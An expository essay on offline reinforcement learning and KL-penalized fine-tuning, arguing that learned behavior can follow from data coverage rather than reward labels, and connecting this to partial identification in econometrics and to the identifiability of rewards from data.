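# When Behavior Follows from Data Coverage Rather Than from the Stated Objective

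## Objective, reward labels and data coverage

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number that the designers attach to its behavior. Changing the reward normally changes the behavior. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report an exception. They reversed the reward labels on recorded attempts at hopping, so that staying upright and moving forward lowered the reward, yet a simulated one-legged robot trained on this data still learned to hop forward. The labels cannot explain this, so the explanation has to lie in which attempts the data contained and how the learning algorithm treated everything they left out. The subject here is when that happens and what it implies about the values a system learns.

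### States, actions and returns

Suppose a delivery company wants software that chooses the turns for its bicycle couriers. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the corner the courier has reached, the time and the delivery address. The *action* is the turn. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. For example, at the corner before the river, one policy might send 90 percent of couriers over the bridge and 10 percent through the underpass. The *reward* might be minus one for each minute on the road and plus twenty for reaching the customer's door. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that the reward function defines what the agent should do and the algorithm determines how to do it.

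To score a policy, one adds up the rewards along a trip and counts later ones for less. This *discounted return* is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten turns away counts for about a third of its face value.

A policy also determines which situations come up. Couriers who never cross the bridge never meet the traffic on the far bank. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write the distribution of visited state-action pairs as

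$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

which is roughly the share of its time that the policy spends at each corner making each turn, with early steps weighted more heavily. The return is the average reward under this distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$. It follows that two policies with the same $d^\pi$ earn the same return under every possible reward, and no choice of labels can make one of them better than the other.

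### Learning on the road and learning from a log

In *online* reinforcement learning, the software directs real couriers, records how long they take, adjusts its policy and repeats, so the current policy generates the data. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log of past trips. Many systems fall in between, storing experience from earlier versions of the policy while collecting more. The case for working offline is that early experiments can hurt people. Jiang and Xie mention patients and students, for whom no accurate simulator exists. Levine and colleagues give a medical example in which the log consists of treatment histories and the actions are the physicians' decisions.

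The simplest use of a log is *behavior cloning*, which copies the recorded actions at their recorded frequencies and ignores rewards. Its known weakness is that one wrong turn puts the courier on a street the log barely covers, where the next turn is more likely to be wrong too. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work on imitation: if a cloned policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can also practice on the states its own policy reaches, with correct answers supplied there, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. For a one-percent error rate and fifty turns, the first bound is 25 mistakes and the second is one half, leaving aside a constant.

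Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on the recorded behavior, not just copy it. It can join the first half of one recorded trip to the second half of another, producing a route that no courier ever rode. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places methods on a continuum from exact copying of the recorded policy to unrestricted maximization of reward. Methods at the unrestricted end risk acting on bad estimates of actions nobody tried. If the software estimates, without evidence, that the riverside path takes two minutes, it will route couriers there, and the training data contain no trip along the path to correct the estimate. Most offline algorithms therefore keep the policy near the data or use *pessimism*, which means assigning low value to whatever the data do not cover.

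Fine-tuning a language model fits the same vocabulary. In the formulation of Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward arrives once the response is complete. One can equally treat the whole response as a single action, so that the policy is the probability of each response to each prompt. Training is online, since the model writes the responses that the reward then scores. But it starts from a *base model*, the model as it stands before this stage, and a common objective includes a penalty for moving away from it:

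$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

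$$\pi^*(x)=\tfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short: the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so it peaks where the two coincide. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses.

The formula multiplies a response's probability under the base model by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. A rare response can become as likely as a common one, but if it starts out a million times less likely, its reward must be about $13.8\beta$ higher. The formula describes an ideal endpoint, and actual training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared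 with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

### Support and frequency

The *support* of a dataset is the set of state-action pairs that occur in it with probability above zero. *LASER* (2026) and most other work on offline learning use this definition. Suppose that of 100 logged trips through the river corner, 90 took the bridge, 10 took the underpass and none took the riverside path. The bridge and the underpass are both in the support, even though the bridge is nine times as common. The support is harder to determine from a finite log, since a turn that couriers take once in ten thousand trips will probably not appear at all. For this reason, *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an action as supported only if its probability exceeds a small threshold.

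Algorithms differ in how much weight they give to frequency, and one formula covers much of the range. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive policies of the form

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the data, $Q$ is the estimated return after taking the action, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the policy favors high estimates. The dial is $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ frequency drops out and, among recorded actions, only the estimates matter. At $\lambda=\alpha$ the formula matches the KL-penalized optimum above, with the recorded policy in the place of the base model. At much larger values the estimates hardly count and the policy crowds onto the commonest recorded action, a regime that Han and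 colleagues class as weighted behavior cloning.

The river corner shows what is at stake. Say the underpass is quicker and carries a label of 1, the bridge carries 0, and $\alpha=1$. Treating the turn as a one-step decision, the formulas give these shares:

| Rule | Underpass, correct labels | Underpass, reversed labels | Riverside path, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 10% | 10% | 0% |
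| KL penalty ($\lambda=\alpha$) | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| Support constraint only ($\lambda=0$) | 73% | 27% | 0% |

No labeling leads couriers to take the riverside path under any of these rules. Under the KL penalty, most couriers cross the bridge with either set of labels because the bridge was so common in the log. Under the pure support constraint, the majority route changes when the labels change. So a claim that "the data fixed the behavior" can mean that the alternatives were absent from the data, or that an alternative was present but too rare for these labels to make it the majority choice. Stronger labels could overturn the result only in the second case.

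*Coverage* extends the idea from single actions to whole policies. It is the extent to which the data include the behaviors a given policy would produce. Jiang and Xie measure it by the largest value of $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, where $d^D$ is the distribution of pairs in the data. If a policy always takes the underpass and reaches the corner as often as the logged couriers did, the ratio there is 10. For a policy that takes the riverside path, the ratio is infinite. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover every policy under consideration, from single-policy coverage, which requires them to cover only the policy one hopes to match. Algorithms with no safeguard against overestimation typically need all-policy coverage.

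Measured coverage depends heavily on whether one counts state-action pairs or whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions, where the logged actions were chosen by coin flip. A policy that always picks the same action has a ratio of 2 if one counts state-action pairs, but $2^{20}$, about a million, if one counts sequences of twenty actions. A log can therefore contain every state-action pair in a sequence without containing the sequence itself.

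### The goal, the stated objective and the labels

The company's intended goal is hot food at the door and no injured couriers. Its *stated objective*, what it says the software is trained to achieve, is short delivery times. The *reward labels* are the numbers attached to the logged trips, and they can be inaccurate measures of even the stated objective. For instance, if couriers tap "delivered" at the gate and then spend four minutes looking for the right staircase, the logged delivery time is too short.

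Language models have the same gaps. In training from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, then use its scores as labels. Korbak and colleagues call any such model a proxy for the underlying preferences, and they note that the people comparing texts agreed with one another only 68 percent of the time in one well-known project and 72 percent in another. Li and colleagues use "true" reward to mean the benchmark's own formula. Reversing it shows how much the algorithm depends on the labels, but not whether the formula captures what anyone wants from a hopping robot.

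Li and colleagues warn that training on the correct reward still produces the wrong behavior if the data is biased against what the user intends, as it may be. For example, if every courier in the logs rode on the sidewalk, a program constrained to stay close to its data will not learn to use the road, however those trips are labeled.

### A two-way test

Behavior can result from data coverage, from the reward labels, or from the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning what the learner tends to do where neither the data nor the labels determine its behavior. At a street corner missing from the log, one program might follow the widest street and another might turn around, though nothing in their training would favor either choice. Pessimism is also an inductive bias that designers add deliberately.

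The test used from here on changes the labels while holding the data fixed, then does the reverse. If behavior stays much the same after the first change but shifts after the second, it depends mainly on coverage. At the river corner, the KL-penalized rule keeps most couriers on the bridge under both labelings. With a log split evenly between bridge and underpass, the same rule with the same correct labels sends 73 percent through the underpass.

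The relabeling needs to change how policies rank by return. Doubling every reward preserves that ranking, so a policy that stays the same after doubling is little evidence that the rewards don't matter, whereas reversing the sign of every reward reverses the ranking. Because the learning algorithm stays constant throughout the test, a behavior that persists after relabeling may depend on both data coverage and the algorithm's inductive bias. Separating the two requires comparing different algorithms on the same data.

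*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that varied the data while keeping the algorithm and reward functions the same. The researchers trained policies for a simulated walker on four tasks, including standing and running, using two datasets. One came from an agent learning to stand, the other from an agent exploring without any task reward. Average performance was 106 percent higher with the exploratory data. The data from the agent learning to stand contained little behavior that would earn a high reward for running.

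In language models, the base model serves as part of the data because it determines which responses training samples and scores, at least at first. Clay and colleagues vary the base model, the prompts and the reward separately, which is the same test with the data divided into base model and prompts.

### Two senses of "values"

People who ask what values a system has learned may be asking what the policy reliably does in situations like those in its training. In this sense, favoring the bridge is one of the routing software's values. Or they may be asking about a goal that would carry over to new situations and explain what the system does there.

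A log of a program's behavior can establish what the program does without establishing its goal. Imagine two routing programs, one that takes the shortest route and one that follows the busiest street. In a company's home town, the busiest street happens to be the shortest way to every address, so the two programs make the same turns and earn the same returns. In a town where the busiest street leads out to the ring road, they turn different ways at the first corner. The home-town log is consistent with either goal, so both remain in what econometricians call the identified set, the set of explanations that the data and assumptions allow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a related distinction for language models between how much reward a model obtains and how it generalizes.

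The same applies to the hopping robot. Its behavior under reversed labels is good evidence that, on those data, hopping did not depend on the sign of the reward. But the behavior is also consistent with a goal of moving forward, a goal of staying upright, a tendency to stay close to familiar states, or no real goal. Distinguishing these explanations would require situations in which they lead to different movements, and more hopping on the same simulated floor does not provide them.

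## Partial identification in econometrics

Economists often face the same problem as someone comparing two routing programs that make the same turns in their home town. The data fit more than one explanation, and more data of the same kind will not help. Applied economists have usually responded by adding assumptions until only one explanation remains. *Partial identification* is the practice of reporting every value that remains possible, then asking which conclusions hold for all of them. Charles Manski developed it into a research program from 1989 on, but Ragnar Frisch had used the idea in 1934. He derived limits on the slope of a regression line when measurement error affects both variables, and called the interval between them a possibility set.

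### Missing answers

Suppose a city asks its tenants whether their heating worked all winter. Eighty percent answer, and 70 percent of those say yes. Tenants who said yes make up $0.8\times0.7=56$ percent of the total. If heating failed for everyone who did not answer, 56 percent is the true share. If it worked for all of them, the true share is 76 percent. Writing $y=1$ for working heating and $z=1$ for a tenant who answered,

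$$P(y=1)=\underbrace{P(y=1|z=1)}_{0.70}\,\underbrace{P(z=1)}_{0.80}+\underbrace{P(y=1|z=0)}_{q}\,\underbrace{P(z=0)}_{0.20}.$$

The survey gives every number except $q$, the share of nonresponding tenants who have working heating, and $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Researchers usually get a single number by assuming that the missing tenants resemble the others, so that $q=0.70$ and the answer is 70 percent. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. The survey's results could not contradict it, and it could be wrong in either direction. Tenants with a broken boiler may be keener to complain, or they may have moved out before the questionnaire arrived. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) retells Manski's own, harder example from 1989. He wanted to know how many homeless people had a home six months later, but interviewers could find only some of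 them again. Getting a home could easily affect whether an interviewer found the person.

The interval for the tenants is 20 points wide because 20 percent did not answer. Surveying a million tenants at the same response rate would not narrow it. Identification problems differ in this way from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that identification problems are often the larger difficulty, although researchers usually report only sampling error. Narrowing the interval requires a higher response rate or an assumption about the people who did not respond.

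The same missing data can affect some estimates more than others. If the city had asked about income, the survey alone could not put an upper limit on the average, because a missing tenant's income could be arbitrarily high. It could still bound the median. With 80 percent of tenants responding, Molinari's formulas place the median income of all tenants between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the reported incomes, whatever the missing tenants earn.

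### Sharp bounds

The share with working heating also lies between 40 and 90 percent, but that interval is wider than the data require. Bounds are *sharp* when every value between them is consistent with the data and the assumptions, so narrowing them would require more data or further assumptions. The interval from 56 to 76 percent is sharp. For example, the true share would be 66 percent if heating worked for half of the tenants who did not answer. The identified set is the set of all values consistent with the data and the assumptions. Molinari calls a set that contains the identified set, and possibly other values, an *outer region*.

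Even when the bound on each quantity is sharp, checking the bounds separately can allow combinations of values that the data exclude. Suppose, in an example adapted from Molinari, that two-thirds of tenants report how many days they went without heating, and their answers are spread evenly between 0 and 3 days. Taken separately, the share of all tenants below one day could be as high as 5/9, and the share below two days could be 6/9. They cannot both be true, because that would leave only 1/9 of tenants between one and two days, and 2/9 of all tenants reported an answer in that range.

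Sharp sets can be hard to compute, so researchers often use a looser set, called an outer region, when it answers their question. For example, if an outer region of possible effects contains no negative values, neither does the sharp set inside it.

### The effect of a treatment

Every study of a treatment has missing data, because a patient who took a drug did not also go without it. Suppose 60 percent of patients took a drug and 80 percent of them recovered, while 50 percent of the others recovered. Out of 100 patients:

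| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 48 | 12 |
| Did not take it | 20 | 20 |

If a coin flip had decided who got the drug, the difference in recovery rates, $0.80-0.50=0.30$, would be a good estimate of the drug's average effect. In ordinary medical records it may not be, because doctors may have given the drug to patients who were likely to recover anyway.

We can bound the effect without assuming anything about how doctors chose. If all 100 patients had taken the drug, the 48 who took it and recovered would still have recovered, and so would anywhere from 0 to 40 of the other 40 patients, so the recovery rate would be between 0.48 and 0.88. If nobody had taken it, the 20 untreated patients who recovered would still have recovered, and so would anywhere from 0 to 60 of the other 60, so the rate would be between 0.20 and 0.80. The effect is the first rate minus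 the second, so it is at least $0.48-0.80=-0.32$ and at most $0.88-0.20=0.68$.

This interval is exactly 1 wide, as it would be for any numbers in the table. The record rules out one direction of effect for each patient. If someone took the drug and recovered, the drug either helped or made no difference. If someone recovered without it, the drug would have either done harm or made no difference. Across the whole table, the drug could have a positive effect only on the $48+20=68$ patients on one diagonal and a negative effect only on the $12+20=32$ on the other. The average effect is lowest if the drug harms all 32 and helps nobody, and highest if it helps all 68 and harms nobody. The two groups together include every patient, so their shares add up to 1, which is the width of the interval. The interval always includes zero because neither group can have fewer than zero members.

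Without data, the effect could be anywhere between $-1$ and 1. The data halve that range, but they cannot establish whether the drug helps on average. The bounds are wider when there are more than two treatments. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Molinari gives the width of the interval for comparing two treatments as 2 minus the combined share of patients who received either one. If a third of the patients had taken some other drug, the interval would be about 1.33 wide.

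Now suppose the drug never hurts anyone. Then none of the 32 patients can have a negative effect, so the lower end of the interval rises from $-0.32$ to 0. The upper end stays at 0.68. Manski introduced this kind of assumption, called *monotone treatment response*, in 1997. It is reasonable for some treatments but not for a drug with serious side effects. The new lower end comes entirely from the assumption, since it would be 0 whatever numbers the table contained.

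### What assumptions cost

Manski argues that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For the drug, making no assumption about the missing outcomes gives $[-0.32,0.68]$, assuming that it never hurts gives $[0,0.68]$, and assuming that treatment was as good as random gives 0.30. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, recommends publishing several estimates like these, each with the assumptions that produce it. Readers who accept that the drug never hurts but doubt that treatment was as good as random can then use $[0,0.68]$ instead of 0.30.

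Researchers can also use an assumption to combine data from several sources. In one of Manski's examples, records from three clinicians give separate bounds on patients' chance of survival of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both ends of this range come from the two wider intervals, so the narrowest, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect the result. If the intervals did not overlap, the assumption of equal survival would be false. The overlap does not show that the assumption is true, though. If one clinician treats healthier patients, the survival rates of all three groups may fall outside the range of 0.5 to 0.6.

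Economic theory can supply assumptions too. In 1944 Jacob Marschak and William Andrews bounded how much a firm's output depends on each of its inputs by assuming that firms maximize profit. They narrowed the bounds further by assuming limits on how much more efficient the best firm could be than the worst. As Tamer recounts, econometricians made little use of this approach for decades. Many preferred to look for whatever assumptions would produce a unique answer, although Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl had warned in 1950 against adopting assumptions for that reason.

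The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that choosing among hypotheses that fit equally well must be partly arbitrary, and he recommended simplicity as one of the criteria. Manski objects that "simple" is vague and that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Statistical learning theory offers a more careful defense, which justifies a preference for simplicity as a means of learning well, without assuming that the truth is simple. This defense supports a method of learning from data, but it does not establish that the discarded hypotheses are false, so they still matter for a decision that depends on them.

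### Choices over time

Economists often observe what people or firms choose and want to infer the payoffs behind those choices, which correspond to the reward function in reinforcement learning. Suppose firms in a given situation enter a market 73 percent of the time. The standard model adds a random shock to the payoff of each option and assumes that the firm takes the option with the higher total. With the usual distribution of shocks, the difference in payoff between entering and staying out is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx1$. Payoffs of 1 for entering and 0 for staying out fit this entry rate, and so do payoffs of 11 and 10.

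When today's choice affects tomorrow's situation, there is more room for different payoffs to fit. A firm that enters this year will not have to pay to enter next year. Its value from action $a$ in state $x$ is

$$v_a(x)=\pi_a(x)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\,|\,x,a\big],$$

where $\pi_a(x)$ is the immediate payoff, $V(x')$ is the expected value of the next state and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the role that $\gamma$ played for the couriers. Choices determine the differences between the $v$'s. Many different sets of immediate payoffs produce the same differences. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not determine payoffs in these models, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how many payoffs remain free.

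Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, illustrate the problem with a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. There are four states, since the firm was either in or out last period and the market is either weak or strong. Two actions in four states give eight payoffs, but the data contain only four independent choice probabilities, one per state, so identifying the payoffs requires four more restrictions. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that the discount factor is also unknown and that most researchers set it between 0.9 and 0.99. Counting the discount factor, the four-state model needs five more restrictions.

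In the example, the true entry cost is 5, the firm receives a scrap value of 4.5 when it leaves, and it pays a fixed cost of 0.5 in every period that it operates. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are those costs with two alternatives that lead to exactly the same choices:

| | Scrap value | Entry cost | Fixed cost per period | 20% of the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
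| No scrap value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| No fixed cost | 9.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

If the scrap value and the entry cost each rise by 1 and the fixed cost falls by 0.1, a firm already in the market gains 1 if it leaves. If it stays, it saves 0.1 now and holds a position worth 1 more next period, which is worth 0.9 today, so it also gains 1. A firm outside the market pays 1 more to enter but gets back the same 0.1 and 0.9, so the value of entering doesn't change. Firms therefore make the same choices as before, and no record of entries and exits could distinguish the rows of the table.

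### Predictions that do not depend on the payoffs

Suppose the government offers every entrant a grant of 1. The predicted response is the same in all three rows because the grant adds 1 to the payoff from entering in each, so an economist can predict the response without knowing which row is true.

A subsidy of 20 percent of the entry cost, by contrast, pays the firm 1 under the true costs, 0.1 if the scrap value is zero, and 2 if the fixed cost is zero. All the rows imply the same behavior so far, but they imply different effects of the subsidy. Their implications can also differ if a policy changes how the firm moves between states. For example, if a new regulation randomly expelled firms from the market without letting them collect their scrap value, the firm's loss would differ across the rows.

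Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a condition that separates these cases. If the policy leads to the same predicted choices under all payoffs that satisfy the assumptions and produce the observed choices, the data determine the prediction even though they do not determine the payoffs.

To write this as a formula, choose one action $J$ as a reference, such as being out of the market. Once its payoffs are fixed in each state, the observed choices determine the payoffs of all the other actions:

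$$\pi_a=M_a\,\pi_J+b_a .$$

The matrix $M_a$ depends on the discount factor and on how actions lead from one state to another, and $b_a$ depends on the observed choice probabilities. If the reference payoffs change by some amount $\delta$, the payoffs of action $a$ must change by $M_a\delta$ to keep the choices the same. Now let the policy multiply the vector of payoffs by a matrix $H$ and perhaps add known amounts. The prediction is unique when

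$$\operatorname{rank}(C_JQ_J)=0,\qquad C_J=\big[\,I,\;-\tilde M_{-J}\,\big]\;H\begin{bmatrix}M_{-J}\\ I\end{bmatrix}.$$

The last block of $C_J$ turns a change in the reference payoffs into a change in all payoffs that leaves observed choices unchanged. $H$ then applies the policy to that change, and the block on the left tests whether the result still leaves choices unchanged. In that block, $\tilde M_{-J}$ is the counterpart of $M_{-J}$ under the policy's discount factor and transitions. The subscript $-J$ means that the matrices for all actions other than $J$ are stacked vertically. $Q_J$ limits the test to changes that satisfy any equalities the researcher has assumed, such as a payoff of zero for staying out. A rank of zero means that no permitted change in the payoffs affects the prediction.

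The grant of 1 passes. It adds a known amount without multiplying anything, so $H$ is the identity matrix. It also leaves transitions unchanged, so $\tilde M_{-J}=M_{-J}$. Therefore $C_J=M_{-J}-M_{-J}=0$.

When the rank is above zero, it counts the independent ways the prediction can vary. The rank is 2 for the 20 percent subsidy, because the entry cost may differ between weak and strong markets. The firm's four predicted choice probabilities therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface. Assuming that the scrap value is the same in both kinds of market reduces the surface to a curve. Inequalities, such as the requirement that costs not be negative, cannot lower the dimension, but they can remove large parts of the surface. In the subsidy example, they matter more than the scrap value assumption.

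### A subsidy for entering a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues chose the true payoffs, so they can compare the bounds with the true effect. With the true costs, the 20 percent entry subsidy lowers the long-run probability that the firm is in the market by 0.064. This happens because the subsidy also makes leaving less costly, since a firm that leaves during a bad spell can return more cheaply. Entries and exits both increase, but in this example the exits have a larger effect on the time spent in the market.

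An economist who sees only the firm's choices does not know its true costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues start with mild assumptions: staying out pays nothing, the entry and fixed costs are not negative, and the firm's variable profits are known from prices and quantities. The effect of the subsidy on the firm's long-run presence in the market then lies between $-0.124$ and 0, so the subsidy cannot increase that presence and might not change it at all. The range includes zero because these assumptions allow an entry cost of zero, in which case a 20 percent subsidy would be worth nothing.

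They then add the assumptions that operating is more profitable in a strong market and that the entry cost is at least what the firm earns in its first period, but no more than it could expect to earn by staying forever. The bounds become $-0.124$ and $-0.034$, so the subsidy must reduce the firm's presence. The payoffs are still unknown. Even among costs that are the same in weak and strong markets, as in the table above, every entry cost from about 3.3 to 10 remains possible. All of these costs imply a subsidy large enough to matter and an effect in the same direction.

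Also assuming that the scrap value does not vary with the market moves the upper end only from $-0.034$ to $-0.042$, although it removes a dimension from the set of possible payoffs. How much an assumption narrows the payoffs is therefore a poor guide to how much it narrows a particular prediction. The same is true of the bounds on other outcomes. Under the mild assumptions, the subsidy changes the firm's long-run average value by between 0 and 1.82, and the limits on entry costs raise the lower end to 0.45. The true change is 0.95.

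Researchers who want a single answer often set the scrap value to zero. In this example, they would then infer an entry cost of 0.5 when the true one is 5, and underestimate the subsidy by a factor of ten. The inferred cost would also contradict the assumption that entering costs at least the first period's earnings, so an economist who held that assumption could use the data to reject a zero scrap value. In an earlier paper, two of the same researchers and Paul Scott found that wrongly setting the scrap value to zero can reverse the predicted sign of a subsidy's effect.

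### Ranking export subsidies

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also apply the method to a published result. In a 2007 study, Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout compared three subsidies the Colombian government could use to encourage exports: one on export revenue, one on the fixed costs of exporting, and one on the cost of starting to export. They ranked the subsidies by the additional long-run export revenue each generates per peso of public money, with the revenue subsidy first, the fixed-cost subsidy second and the entry subsidy last. To obtain this ranking, they assumed, among other things, that scrap values are zero and that entry and fixed costs do not vary with market conditions.

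The new analysis uses the same data on 64 producers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991, but replaces those assumptions with the ones from the entry example. The estimated return per peso is:

| Subsidy | Mild assumptions | Adding limits on profits and entry costs | Adding constant scrap values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
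| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value under every set of assumptions because it changes revenues in the data by a known percentage. As with the grant of 1, the response does not depend on which of the possible payoffs is true. Under the mild assumptions, the fixed-cost subsidy might still be better. With the limits on profits and entry costs added, the revenue subsidy is better than both others, but the ranges for the fixed-cost and entry subsidies overlap unless scrap values are assumed to be constant.

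So second and third place depend on an assumption about how much firms recover when they stop exporting, and data on that amount are rare. If firms recover more by leaving when their export revenue is low, an entry subsidy would encourage weak exporters to enter and leave while strong exporters stayed, and firms with high revenue would do more of the exporting. Assuming constant scrap values rules out this possibility.

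These ranges leave out sampling error, which is large with 64 producers. Even under all the assumptions, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy and from 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy. The estimates in the last column therefore support the published ranking, but with considerable statistical uncertainty.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Statisticians raised this objection before partial identification had a name. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested worst-case calculations for missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran considered the results too large to be useful. Marc Nerlove, reviewing Marschak and Andrews in 1965, saw a "fundamental defect" in an approach that could only restrict the possible values to a range. The drug example gives the objection some force, because the answer that a drug may help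 or harm is of little use to a hospital that asks whether it works.

Manski replies that a wide interval correctly describes what the data and the accepted assumptions support, and that replacing it with a single number hides the uncertainty without reducing it. Tamer adds that the calculation without assumptions is only meant as a starting point, and that data combined with theory are often informative when data alone are not. He also notes that researchers who insist on a single number still have to report a confidence interval around it, so they already work with ranges in practice.

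The bounds vary in usefulness. The firm-entry bounds determine the direction of an effect. Hao and colleagues get a more surprising result from farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For a group of fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 percent of the time, they add only one assumption to the standard model, that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. This puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, which is a fairly wide range but entirely below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume.

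A decision may also be possible when the sign of an effect is unknown. Manski recommends the *minimax-regret* rule, which picks the option whose largest possible loss, relative to the best choice, is smallest. Suppose the hospital must give the drug to everyone or to no one, and knows only that its effect lies between $-0.32$ and 0.68. Giving the drug could lose at most 32 recoveries per 100 patients, and withholding it could lose up to 68, so the rule favors giving it. Someone who puts more weight on avoiding harm than on missing a benefit could reasonably use the same interval to decide otherwise.

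The harder objection is that researchers must choose which assumptions to relax. Tamer concedes that they can't guard against every plausible model and have to concentrate on the assumptions they find most doubtful. The entry example relaxes assumptions about costs but keeps the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks and the idea that firms maximize their long-run payoff. If real firms follow habit instead, the true costs may lie outside the bounds. Researchers can sometimes detect such a mistake because no payoffs fit both the data and the assumptions, but the assumptions can be wrong even when some payoffs fit.

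## The rewards that a dataset leaves open

A reward function explains a policy's choices as payoffs explain a firm's, so the economists' method also applies when the unknown is the reward. The rewards that fit the data and the assumptions make up the *feasible reward set*. "The possible rewards" can refer to several different sets, though, and a conclusion that holds for every reward in one set may not hold for every reward in another.

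At the river corner, the bridge has a reward label of 0 in the log and the underpass has a label of 1, but there are no trips along the riverside path. Even if the company trusts those labels, the reward for the riverside path could be anything. The range of rewards that match the labels for logged choices and vary freely elsewhere shows how much better or worse than expected a new route could be.

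Now suppose the company has no labels but watches its best courier, who always takes the underpass. If the courier chooses well, the underpass must be worth at least as much as either alternative. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers rewards from behavior in this way. It finds the rewards under which the courier's behavior is optimal, and thus the goals that could explain the choice.

To find out how much the routing software's learning algorithm depends on its labels, a researcher instead needs a class of deliberately wrong labels, such as all zeros and the original labels reversed, and checks how much the algorithm's behavior would change under them. The researcher chooses this class, so collecting more data doesn't shrink it.

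| Reward for bridge, underpass, riverside path | Matches the labels | Explains the best courier | Belongs to the wrong-label class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |

(The log has no label for the riverside path, so the third number doesn't affect the last column.)

A conclusion is *reward-robust* if it holds for every reward in a named set. "The underpass is at least as good as the bridge" holds for every reward that matches the labels and every reward that explains the courier's behavior, but not for every reward in the wrong-label class. The hopping robot that kept hopping under reversed labels is evidence about a class of wrong labels.

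### When the ambiguity does no harm

A company that wants only the best route doesn't need to know its exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce, given unlimited samples. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and no amount of that data can separate them. An application is another function $g$, which takes a reward and returns whatever one wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data source if

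$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)\qquad\text{for all rewards }R_1,R_2.$$

Every reward in a group must lead to the same answer. The rank condition for firms' payoffs tests this requirement in one family of models.

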